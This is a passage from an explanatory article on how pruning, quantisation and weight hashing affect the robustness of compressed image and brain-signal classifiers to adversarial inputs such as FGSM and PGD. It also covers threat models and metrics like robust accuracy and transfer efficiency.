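# Model compression and adversarial inputs: how pruning, quantisation and weight hashing change the robustness of deep networks

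## Compressed networks and adversarial inputs: the background

Model compression makes a neural network smaller so that it takes less memory, time and energy to run. An adversarial input is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. Both matter when a network runs on cheap hardware that an attacker can reach.

For example, an alarm company might train an image classifier on a server to tell intruders from cats and empty yards. The trained network has tens of millions of weights, each a 32-bit floating-point number, and the security camera has neither the memory nor the power to run it. So the engineers delete most of the weights, round the rest to 8 bits and copy the result into the camera. If the company tested its classifier against adversarial inputs at all, it may well have tested the version on the server, although an attacker would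 face the version in the camera. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) also worry that an intelligence agency could buy the consumer camera, work out how to defeat it, and then defeat government products that derive from the same full network.

The server runs the original network, with weights W, and the camera runs the compressed network, with weights φ(W). The reshaping function φ maps the original weights to the compressed ones. The compressed network's robustness to adversarial inputs depends heavily on how φ changes the quantities that an attacker computes.

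Engineers compress networks mainly because fetching data from memory takes so much energy. On a 45-nanometre chip, fetching a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, while adding two floating-point numbers takes 0.9. According to *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015), a network with a billion connections that processes 20 frames a second would use 12.8 watts for those fetches alone, far more than a phone or a small camera can supply.

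### From pixels to a loss, and back to the pixels

A classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and passes every sum through a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and they serve as the next layer's input. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit z_j. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

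p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "intruder", "cat" and "empty yard" give shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's share. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows an intruder and 2.41 if it shows an empty yard.

To lower this loss during training, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Carrying the same calculation one step further back gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, which is called the input gradient and written ∇ₓL. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

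For a network with a single layer the input gradient has a short formula. Let w_ji be the weight from pixel i to class j, and let t_j be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

∂L/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ji · (p_j − t_j)

Each term is a weight times an error. Compression changes the weights, and therefore the shares p_j, so it can affect both factors. The formula for a deep network is longer but contains the same kinds of factors.

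### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero. With M for a mask of zeros and ones that has the same shape as W, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the pruned weights are

W′ = W ⊙ M

The usual mask selects weights by magnitude, with M_ij = 1 where |W_ij| is at least some threshold c and M_ij = 0 elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.1, the weights 0.83, −0.07, 0.31 and −0.58 become 0.83, 0, 0.31 and −0.58. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) counts this among the simplest and most effective selection rules. The rule also extends to groups of weights. For example, engineers can add up the absolute values in each filter (the small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image) and remove the filters with the smallest totals.

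Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, pruned AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, down to 6.7 million without losing accuracy on the ImageNet photograph benchmark. The first convolutional layer, which works directly on the pixels, kept 84 percent of its weights, while the largest fully connected layer kept 9 percent.

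Those figures depend on fine-tuning, that is, training the compressed network further while the compression stays in place. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove about half of the connections without losing accuracy, but accuracy had begun to drop by the time a third were left. With fine-tuning, it dropped only when about a tenth were left. Several rounds of pruning and fine-tuning worked better than one large cut, raising the reduction on AlexNet from fivefold to ninefold. The fine-tuning took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

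Fine-tuning also matters for security because it changes the weights that survive pruning. W ⊙ M describes the network exactly only immediately after pruning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each compressed network for 300 to 350 passes through the training data, after which the weight that started at 0.83 may have a different value. Their pruning method, dynamic network surgery, even allows deleted weights to return if they grow large enough later. So an attacker usually faces a compressed network whose remaining weights also differ somewhat from the original's.

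### Quantisation

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a grid of evenly spaced values. With a step of Δ,

Q(w) = Δ · clip(round(w/Δ), n, p)

where n and p are the smallest and largest integers that the bit width allows, −128 and 127 for 8 bits. With Δ = 0.25 the four weights from the pruning example become 0.75, 0, 0.25 and −0.5. No weight inside the range moves by more than Δ/2. A weight beyond the range lands on its edge and may move much further. A larger step widens the range and coarsens the rounding, so the engineer has to trade one error against the other. The reward, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, calculate it, is that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. To get the cheaper arithmetic, engineers have to round the activations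 as well as the weights.

Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a trained network, using perhaps 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images to help choose the step sizes. At 8 bits, the network often loses little accuracy. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet50 went from 76.07 to 75.87 percent accuracy on ImageNet. Some networks lose much more with 4-bit weights. The object detector EfficientDet-D1 fell from a score of 40.08 to 0.31 when all the weights in a layer shared one step size, but only to 35.08 when each output channel had its own.

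Quantisation-aware training applies rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. When Nagel and colleagues rounded a ResNet18 to 4-bit weights and activations, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.7 percent at full precision to under 10 percent. Quantisation-aware training brought it back up to 68.4 percent. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) puts the lowest workable precision at about 4 bits for rounding after training and 1 bit for rounding during it.

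Training through a rounding step is difficult because a rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined everywhere and backpropagation has no useful gradient to pass back. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. It rounds as usual on the forward pass but ignores the rounding on the backward pass, using a derivative of 1 for values inside the grid's range and 0 for values outside it. The method goes back to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, and *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) gave it its name. The resulting gradient estimate is biased, and although its sign is right for one layer of hard thresholds, it can be wrong through several layers. Some researchers use the same name for a more principled estimator designed for units that switch on at random, as *A Principled Bayesian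 Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

The trick is still widely used, but it has limits. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) simulates networks of noisy physical components. Accuracy stayed below roughly 93 percent when the hidden layer used the plain version of the trick, but rose above 98 percent when that layer used a different estimator.

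When activations are rounded, the staircase also affects attackers, because it lies on the path from pixels to loss. The true input gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and an attacker needs the straight-through estimator, or something like it, to find a direction in which to change the input. Rounding only the weights adds no steps to that path, so the input gradient exists as before.

### Weight hashing

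Weight hashing makes many connections share one stored value. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick*, proposed it under the name HashedNets for phones and other devices that run networks trained on a server. The weight between unit j of one layer and unit i of the next is

V_ij = ξ(i,j) · w_h(i,j)

Here h is a hash function, which maps each pair (i,j) to a group number from 1 to K in a fixed but seemingly random way. The list w holds one value per group, and w_h(i,j) is the value for the connection's group. A second hash function, ξ, returns +1 or −1 to cancel the bias that would arise from unrelated connections sharing a group. The device can recompute both functions as needed, so it stores only the K values in w, and a smaller K means stronger compression.

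Their example is a network with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. It has 24 connections, 16 in one layer and 8 in the other. With three groups per layer, the device stores 6 numbers, a quarter as many. An ordinary network with 6 weights, four inputs and two outputs could have only one hidden unit.

Training needs only a small change. The gradient for a shared value is the sum of the gradients of all the connections in its group, each multiplied by its sign from ξ. The grouping is fixed before training begins and does not depend on what the weights would otherwise have been. Pruning and rounding start from a particular original network and stay near it, at least at first, whereas a hashed network shares the original's architecture and training data but learns its own weights, so the notation φ(W) fits it only loosely.

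Hashing has not been an especially good way to save memory. In *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression*, Baktash, Natale and Viennot (2019) found that pruning worked substantially better in small networks with one hidden layer, tested on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and harder variants of it. A pruned network with 1 percent of its connections left still classified 94.3 percent of the plain digits correctly. Small convolutional networks with as few parameters as the hashed ones also beat them at every level of compression. These are toy networks, but hashing is also absent from a later review of the field, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023), which covers only pruning and quantisation.

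HashNet is easily confused with HashedNets, Chen's weight-hashing technique. Cao, Long and colleagues (2017) used the name HashNet for an image search method. It trains a network to turn each picture into a short string of +1s and −1s, with similar strings for similar pictures, so that a computer can search millions of them quickly. This shortens the description of the image but does not reduce the number of weights in the network. *A survey on deep hashing for image retrieval* (2020) accordingly treats it as a retrieval method. Yet *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the first study of adversarial inputs on hashed networks, uses "HashNet" to mean weight hashing and cites both Chen's and Cao's papers for it. The misnaming predates Cao's method, since *Deep Compression* called Chen's technique "HashNet" in 2015. In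 the security literature, "HashNet" nearly always refers to shared weights.

### Deep Compression: several methods in a row

Engineers seldom stop at one method. The best-known combination is the *Deep Compression* pipeline, which has three stages.

It begins with magnitude pruning and fine-tuning. Next, for each layer separately, a clustering algorithm (k-means) sorts the surviving weights into k clusters of similar values, and every weight in a cluster takes the cluster's central value. The device stores the k central values and, for each connection, a short index into that list. If a layer has n connections and each weight took b bits, the storage shrinks by a factor of

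r = nb / (n·log₂k + kb)

Sixteen weights of 32 bits take 512 bits. Four shared values of 32 bits plus sixteen 2-bit indices take 160 bits, so r = 3.2. A second round of fine-tuning then adjusts the shared values. The last stage compresses the result further with a Huffman code, which gives frequent symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones.

AlexNet shrank from 240 to 6.9 megabytes in this way, and VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 552 to 11.3, neither with any loss of accuracy. Pruning or clustering alone began to reduce AlexNet's accuracy once the network was below about 8 percent of its original size, but combining them compressed it to 3 percent without loss.

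Like hashing, the clustering stage makes connections share values, but Han and colleagues group the connections after training, by similarity, so that the shared values approximate the original weights. They therefore need an index for every connection, which hashing does not require. Only the pruning and clustering stages can affect how the network responds to adversarial inputs. Huffman coding is lossless, so the device recovers the encoded values exactly and the network responds to every input as it did before coding.

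### FGSM, PGD and the budget

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could simply paint a cat over the intruder. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget ε. The usual measure is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single input value:

‖x_adv − x‖∞ = max_i |x_adv,i − x_i| ≤ ε

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1 at the same time.

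The simplest attack spends the whole budget in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for all the network's weights and y for the correct label. Every pixel goes up by ε if that raises the loss and down by ε if that raises it. The size of the gradient plays no part, only its sign. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9 percent. On a colour photograph, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the verdict of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time.

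Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the sum of many small changes. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, an attack that changes each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the unit's sum by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.05 in size and a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel, the sum moves by 3.9, easily enough to overturn logits of 2, 1 and 0. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The arithmetic is correct for one linear layer, but although the attack also works on deep networks, it is doubtful that this explains why. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from a normal image to its FGSM version and found more bends there than in random directions, the opposite of what a nearly linear network should show.

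Since the gradient at x holds only near x, a series of small steps does better than one big one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x^(t), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to within ε of its original value. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from other points, keeping the best result.

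Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from experiments on ordinary full-precision networks. The conjecture also depends on the gradients being informative, which they may not be in a network with rounded activations.

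### Direct and transfer attacks

Both formulas contain θ, which can stand for the weights of the compressed network or those of another network. In a direct attack, the attacker computes the input gradient on the network they want to fool. In a transfer attack, they compute it on one network and use the resulting adversarial input against another.

Someone who buys the camera and extracts its network can attack that network directly. An attacker who knows only the public network that the company started from has to compute the attack on that network and hope it also works on the camera's. The buyer can also compute an attack on the camera's network and try it on the company's server.

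One of the early surprises was that networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial input. The rate of transfer varies widely. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked one of each pair with DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The resulting inputs also fooled the other network 7 percent of the time for a small digit classifier and 60 percent of the time for a small classifier of colour photographs. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues built their most robust network by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. It classified 46 percent of images correctly under the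 strongest direct attacks and more than 64 percent under transfer attacks. A company that tested its camera only with transfer attacks would therefore overestimate the camera's robustness.

### Compressing the image is a different subject

Another line of research compresses the input image instead of the network. A defender may save each image with fewer bits per pixel before classifying it, in the hope that the rounding removes the attacker's small changes. Feature squeezing is a well-known defence of this kind. Such defences change the input x, whereas model compression replaces the weights W with φ(W). Results for one do not carry over to the other. Pavlitska and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 in which a kind of quantisation meant for input images reduced robustness when applied to the hidden layers.

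A network with quantised activations often rounds its input too, because its first layer has to work in low-precision arithmetic. This rounding can remove a perturbation smaller than half a quantisation step before it reaches any weights, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the compressed weights has to check for it separately.

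## The combined threat model and how its effects are measured

Before a company tests its camera, it has to describe the kind of attacker it is worried about, which researchers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this description into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because the company can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic and a critic can defeat any classifier by covering the lens.

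Compression complicates the knowledge part, because there are now two networks and the attacker may have one, the other or both.

### Two factors instead of one

Liu and colleagues brought compression into the threat model in 2018. Their attacker has full access to the original network, the compressed network and the data, and wants to make the network give a wrong answer with a change too small to notice. For the original network F, the attacker's problem is

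minimise ‖δ‖ subject to F(X + δ) = Y*

Here X is the normal input, δ is the change and Y* is an output that differs from the correct one. For the compressed network F_H, whose weights are φ(W), it becomes

minimise ‖δ_H‖ subject to F_H(X + δ_H) = Y*

Liu and colleagues call the original problem single-factor, because only the input varies, and the new one multi-factor, because the weights vary too. The attacker still controls only the input, since the engineer has already chosen φ.

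To argue that the two problems have different answers, Liu and colleagues look at one layer. Its sums under attack are

W(X + δ) = WX + Wδ

φ(W)(X + δ) = φ(W)X + φ(W)δ

This step is ordinary algebra and holds exactly. Liu and colleagues then assume that f(WX) ≈ f(φ(W)X) on normal data, where f is the fixed function that follows the sums, because engineers try to compress a network without losing accuracy. They conclude that the two networks will respond quite differently to the same δ, but they do not derive this. The assumption concerns only normal inputs, so Wδ and φ(W)δ could still be either similar or very different.

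An example shows how much they can differ. Take again the unit with 784 inputs and an average weight size of 0.05, whose sum moved by 3.9 when an attacker changed every pixel by 0.1. Suppose the smaller half of its weights average 0.02 in size and the larger half 0.08, and the engineer prunes the smaller half. The same change to the image then moves the sum by 0.1 × 392 × 0.08, or 3.1, which is a fifth less. On normal images the pruned weights may have contributed almost nothing, either because their positive and negative products cancelled or because the pixels they multiplied were usually black. If the pruned weights had averaged 0.002 instead of 0.02, removing them would have reduced the attack's effect by only about 2 percent.

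More generally, the two responses of a single unit cannot differ by more than the perturbation budget times the total change in its weights:

|Wδ − φ(W)δ| ≤ ε · Σ_i |w_i − φ(w)_i|

Rounding to a grid with a step of 0.01 moves each weight inside the grid's range by at most 0.005. With 784 inputs and a budget of 0.1, the difference is therefore at most 0.39. In practice it will be far smaller, typically around 0.01, because rounding moves about as many weights up as down. The bound is of little use for hashing, because the hashed weights may be far from the original ones.

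Hashing also makes it hard to read f(WX) ≈ f(φ(W)X) literally. The tenth hidden unit of a hashed network may be unrelated to the tenth hidden unit of the original, so the two layers can produce quite different numbers even if the networks usually choose the same class. The assumption can only be about the final classifications. If each network classifies 99 percent of the same images correctly, both are correct, and therefore agree, on at least 98 percent of them. This agreement does not show how either network classifies perturbed images.

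Two other steps in the argument are not rigorous. Liu and colleagues write the change in a layer's output as f(Wδ), which is correct only if f is linear. If f replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, raising its input from −1 to −0.5 does not change the output, but f(0.5) is 0.5. They also infer from the differences between the two networks that the smallest successful change will probably differ too. This is plausible, but two networks can disagree about many inputs and still have the same nearest error to a particular X.

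The experiments also do not match the argument. The argument is about giving the same δ to both networks, which amounts to a transfer attack, but Liu and colleagues computed each attack on the network that they then tested. Their success rates may therefore show that the compressed network is harder to attack directly, but not that an attack computed on the original becomes weaker when applied to the compressed copy.

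### Which network the attacker has

Zhao and colleagues distinguished three scenarios, based on where the attacker computes the adversarial input and where they use it.

| Computed on → used against | What the attacker can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed → the same compressed network | The whole compressed network, including its gradients | Someone buys the camera and extracts its network |
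| Original → compressed | The original network, but no gradients from the compressed one | A firm compresses a public network for its device, and the attacker downloads the public version |
| Compressed → original | The compressed network only | A malware author studies the small detector in an offline anti-virus module in order to evade the firm's full detector |

If an attack built on a compressed network also works on the hidden original, the attacker can try it on every other product the firm has derived from that original. Zhao and colleagues compare this with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that forced the owners of many unrelated systems to install patches. One adversarial input that worked across a product range could force similar upgrades, which are often difficult on small embedded devices.

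The scenarios leave out some realistic attackers. In the original-to-compressed case, the attacker gets no gradients from the compressed network, but someone who owns the device can still give it images and record its answers. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe two attacks of this kind. A score-based attack uses the network's output probabilities, often to estimate the gradient, while a decision-based attack needs only the predicted class. Both take many queries, which is not much of an obstacle for someone who owns the device.

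Some researchers rule out such queries. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker full access to one substitute network, but no parameters, gradients or answers from the target. This is a good way to measure how well adversarial inputs transfer between networks, but a poor estimate of what a determined customer could do to a camera.

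The direct attack should be the default for judging the security of a compressed network. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system except small secrets that its owner can easily replace, such as random numbers drawn for each input. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. A network that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. An attacker who has both networks can compute attacks on each and use whichever works better, so their best attack is at least as strong as the best transfer attack.

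### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Once the company has chosen an attacker, it needs a number. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Dong and colleagues write it as

A_robust = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ C(x_i^adv) = y_i ]

where C is the classifier, N is the number of test inputs, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

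Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that calculating this exactly is generally intractable, even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of inputs still classified correctly. Since the attack may miss some changes that would cause errors, the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

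Robust accuracy counts errors at a fixed budget, whereas Liu and colleagues' formulation minimises the change needed to cause an error. For a perfect attacker, the two give the same information. Suppose the smallest successful changes for three images are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can cause errors on two images, so robust accuracy is one third. At 0.01, it is 100 percent. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy over the whole range of budgets because they found that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget or the number of attack steps. A claim that a compressed network is more robust than its original may therefore hold only at some budgets.

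For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, Dong and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack leaves 300 of those 900 correct. The attack success rate is 600/900, or 67 percent. If the other 100 images stay misclassified, the network's robust accuracy is 300/1,000, or 30 percent.

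Other researchers define attack success rate slightly differently. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong answer under attack, so it would give 70 percent in this example because it includes the 100 images that the network already got wrong without the attack. To avoid counting such errors, they test only on images that all the networks under comparison classify correctly beforehand. On such a set, attack success rate is 100 percent minus robust accuracy.

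Liu and colleagues instead record the network's prediction for the normal image, perturb the image with increasing strength up to a fixed limit, and count a success as soon as the prediction changes, without checking whether the first prediction was correct. Nana Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes two measures. Prediction-change robustness is the probability that a perturbation leaves the prediction the same, whether or not it was correct. Corrupted-instance robustness accuracy is the probability that the prediction under perturbation is correct, which most work on adversarial inputs calls robust accuracy.

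Prediction-change robustness measures how consistently a network keeps its prediction under attack, whether or not that prediction was correct. Ignoring correctness hardly matters on MNIST, where a decent network gets about 99 percent of the digits right, but it matters a great deal for an inaccurate network. For example, a camera that answers "empty yard" to every picture has perfect prediction-change robustness, even though it misses every intruder.

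Robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy as well as on resistance to attack, so it is awkward for comparing networks with different clean accuracy. *RobustBlack* uses attack success rate for this reason. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) raises a similar objection to comparing robust accuracy curves across such networks. The problem is common in this field because compression often lowers clean accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy does not always solve it.

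### Transfer efficiency

To measure how much strength an attack loses on its way from one network to another, one can compare the transfer attack with a direct attack on the same target. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, a study of compressed networks that decode brain signals, use the ratio

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

All three accuracies are measured on the target network. A_transfer is its accuracy under an attack computed on the other network, and A_direct is its accuracy under an attack computed on the target itself. If a camera's network has 90 percent clean accuracy, 30 percent under a direct attack and 45 percent under an attack computed on the server's network, then TE is (90 − 45)/(90 − 30), or 0.75, meaning the transfer attack lowers accuracy by three quarters as much as the direct attack.

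A TE of 1 means that an attack built on the wrong network does as much damage as one built on the target, and a TE of 0 means that the transfer attack does no damage. The ratio can also exceed 1, but an attacker who knows the target should never do worse than one who does not. A value clearly above 1 therefore suggests that the direct attack was weaker than it should have been, perhaps because of gradient masking.

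Other researchers have used similar ratios. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides the target's error rate under a transfer attack by its error rate under a direct attack. Wang and colleagues divide the two attack success rates and call the result normalised transfer success. All of these ratios are equal if the target classifies every test input correctly before the attack, so that A_clean is 100 percent, but otherwise they can differ. For the camera above, the ratio of error rates is 55/70, or 0.79 instead of 0.75, because the 10 percent of pictures that the network always got wrong count as errors under both attacks.

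The budget also affects transfer efficiency. With a large enough budget, both the direct and the transfer attack push accuracy as low as it will go, and transfer efficiency approaches 1 however different the two networks are. Rehman and Shafique saw this at their larger budgets. Wang and colleagues worry that, at the common budget of 16/255, an attack may damage an image so badly that any network would struggle, which looks like transfer even if the two networks have no weakness in common. They prefer 4/255 for attacks that aim for any wrong answer. High transfer efficiency at one large budget is therefore weak evidence about what a compressed network inherited.

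### Adding up the two factors

Transfer efficiency compares two attacks on one network. Liu and colleagues' multi-factor problem raises another question, which is whether compression and attack together do more harm than one would expect from each alone. One can answer it with four accuracies: the original's without and with an attack, A_0 and A_att, and the compressed network's without and with an attack, A_comp and A_both. The interaction is the accuracy drop with both factors minus the two separate drops:

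I = (A_0 − A_both) − (A_0 − A_comp) − (A_0 − A_att)

If I is zero, the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms. If I is positive, the combined harm is greater than that sum, and if it is negative, the combined harm is smaller. Medical statisticians calculate much the same thing when they test two treatments in one trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines additive interaction with the same four terms but the opposite sign, because it uses response rates instead of losses.

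The formula also simplifies to

I = (A_comp − A_both) − (A_0 − A_att)

which is the accuracy that the attack takes from the compressed network minus the accuracy that it takes from the original.

Rehman and Shafique's results are a good worked example. Their networks use brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. Each attack is a direct PGD attack with a budget of 0.005. The last two columns are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

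| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Lost to the attack (points) | Interaction (points) | Loss as a share of clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.39 | 22.83 | 34.56 | – | 60.2 |
| 50% pruned | 58.38 | 23.60 | 34.78 | +0.22 | 59.6 |
| 70% pruned | 25.96 | 24.01 | 1.95 | −32.61 | 7.5 |

The attack alone lowers accuracy by 34.56 points. Pruning half of the weights, without the attack, raises accuracy by 0.99 points. Together they lower it by 57.39 − 23.60 = 33.79 points. The interaction is 33.79 + 0.99 − 34.56 = 0.22 points, or about one recording in 450, so the effects of pruning and the attack are almost exactly additive here.

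The plus sign should not be treated as meaningful. The attack lowers the pruned network's accuracy by slightly more points than the original's, but by a slightly smaller share of clean accuracy, 59.6 percent against 60.2. Pruning therefore looks marginally harmful on the difference scale but marginally helpful on the ratio scale. This problem is well known in epidemiology, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that both the presence and the size of an interaction depend on which scale is used. Since the direction changes with the scale and the amounts are this small, it is sensible to conclude that pruning half the weights made no real difference to the direct attack.

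### Why 70 percent pruning looks protective

The figures are much larger for the network with 70 percent of its weights removed. It loses 31.43 points from pruning alone and 34.56 from the attack alone, so the combined loss would be 65.99 points if the effects were additive. The actual combined loss is only 33.38 points, which gives an interaction of −32.61. Taken at face value, this means that heavy pruning cancelled nearly all of the attack's effect.

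The heavily pruned network had an accuracy of 25.96 percent before any attack. Guessing among four classes gives 25 percent, so the network had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

The interaction has to be negative in this case, because the two separate drops add up to 65.99 points and the original network's accuracy was only 57.39%. Even if the attack had made the pruned network get every recording wrong, the combined drop would have been 57.39 points and the interaction −8.60, which would have counted as protection.

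If small changes to the signal could steer the network's guesses, an attacker could turn the quarter of recordings it happened to get right into errors, pushing accuracy below chance and towards zero. Accuracy stayed at 24 percent, most likely because the network's answers hardly depend on the signal any more. A network that gives the same class for almost every recording would behave this way. Its accuracy would be about 25 percent with or without an attack, its attack success rate would be close to zero, and its prediction-change robustness would be nearly perfect by Nana Liu's definition, but a patient using it to control a wheelchair would get the wrong movement about three times out of four.

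Attack success rate does not reveal the problem. Aggregate accuracies do not show which recordings changed, but if the attack never corrects a wrong answer by accident, Dong and colleagues' success rate equals the share of clean accuracy lost. On that assumption, the success rate falls from 60 percent for the original network to 7.5 percent for the heavily pruned one, and someone who saw only those two numbers might well recommend the pruning as a defence. Dividing by clean accuracy was meant to make networks with different clean accuracies comparable. It works reasonably well when those accuracies are 57 and 58 percent, but not when one of the networks has stopped classifying.

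Robust accuracy alone is also misleading, though less so. It rises by 1.18 points, from 22.83 to 24.01 percent, while clean accuracy falls by more than 31 points. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), recommends evaluating accuracy and robustness together and plotting one against the other, which at least makes the loss visible. But NIST also notes that the plot cannot rank two methods when one is more accurate and the other more robust, so strictly speaking it does not rule out the useless network either. An engineer also has to set a minimum clean accuracy and reject any network below it.

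Rehman and Shafique do this by classifying the 70 percent result as over-compression instead of robustness and basing their conclusions on the compressed networks that kept their clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' formulation already assumes the same condition, that f(WX) ≈ f(φ(W)X) on normal data. The heavily pruned network violates this assumption, so its interaction of −32.61 points does not count as a solution to the multi-factor problem.

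Restricting the test to inputs that every network classifies correctly does not fix the comparison either. If the heavily pruned network is one of the networks, at most 26 percent of the recordings qualify, and if it gives nearly the same answer every time, most of those will belong to a single class. Transfer efficiency is also very sensitive to small changes in accuracy for this network, because its denominator is only 1.95 points. A change of 0.2 points in accuracy under the transfer attack would move the ratio by 0.10, compared with 0.006 when the original network is the target.

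## Hashed weights under attack

Attacks succeeded less often against the most compressed hashed network that Liu and colleagues tested in 2018 than against the original. Over-compression cannot explain this, because the hashed networks kept their clean accuracy. The most compressed one stored one value for every 64 connections and still classified 99.13 percent of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.29 percent for the original. Whether the lower attack success rate counts as robustness depends largely on how the attacks worked.

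### The gradient of a hashed layer

A hashed layer computes its output like any other layer, except that its weights come from a short list:

z_i^(l+1) = Σ_j w_h(i,j) · ξ(i,j) · a_j^(l)

a_i^(l+1) = f(z_i^(l+1))

Here a_j^(l) is the activation of unit j in layer l, z is the sum, and f is the fixed function applied to z. As before, h determines which stored value each connection uses, and ξ determines its sign.

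To get the input gradient, the attacker starts at the output and works backwards. With softmax and the cross-entropy loss, each output has an error term equal to its share minus its target, p_j − t_j. The error terms of the earlier layers follow from those of the layer after them:

δ_j^(l) = f′(z_j^(l)) · Σ_i w_h(i,j) · ξ(i,j) · δ_i^(l+1)

where f′ is the slope of f. This is the version that Chen and colleagues derived for training. Liu and colleagues print it with a wrong index on the last term. The pixels have no function f of their own, so the last step back is simply

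∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i w_h(i,j) · ξ(i,j) · δ_i

with δ_i for the error terms of the first hidden layer.

Suppose a pixel connects to three hidden units and the layer stores only two values, 0.3 and −0.2. The hash functions assign 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3 to the three connections, with the signs +, − and −, so the weights in use are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. If the units' error terms are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, the gradient for the pixel is 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.06 = 0.07, so making the pixel brighter raises the loss.

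Nothing in this calculation hinders the attacker. Unlike rounding activations, hashing weights does not introduce a step function between the pixels and the loss. An attacker who knows both hash functions can reconstruct the full weight matrix and run any standard attack on it.

### HFGSM and HJSMA

Liu and colleagues used this gradient in two existing attacks and added "hardware-oriented" to their names. One of them, HFGSM, is the fast gradient sign method with the hashed gradient.

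HJSMA comes from the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, which changes a few influential pixels instead of all of them. The attacker chooses a wrong class t and gives each pixel i a score:

S_i = 0 if ∂F_t/∂x_i < 0 or Σ_{o≠t} ∂F_o/∂x_i > 0

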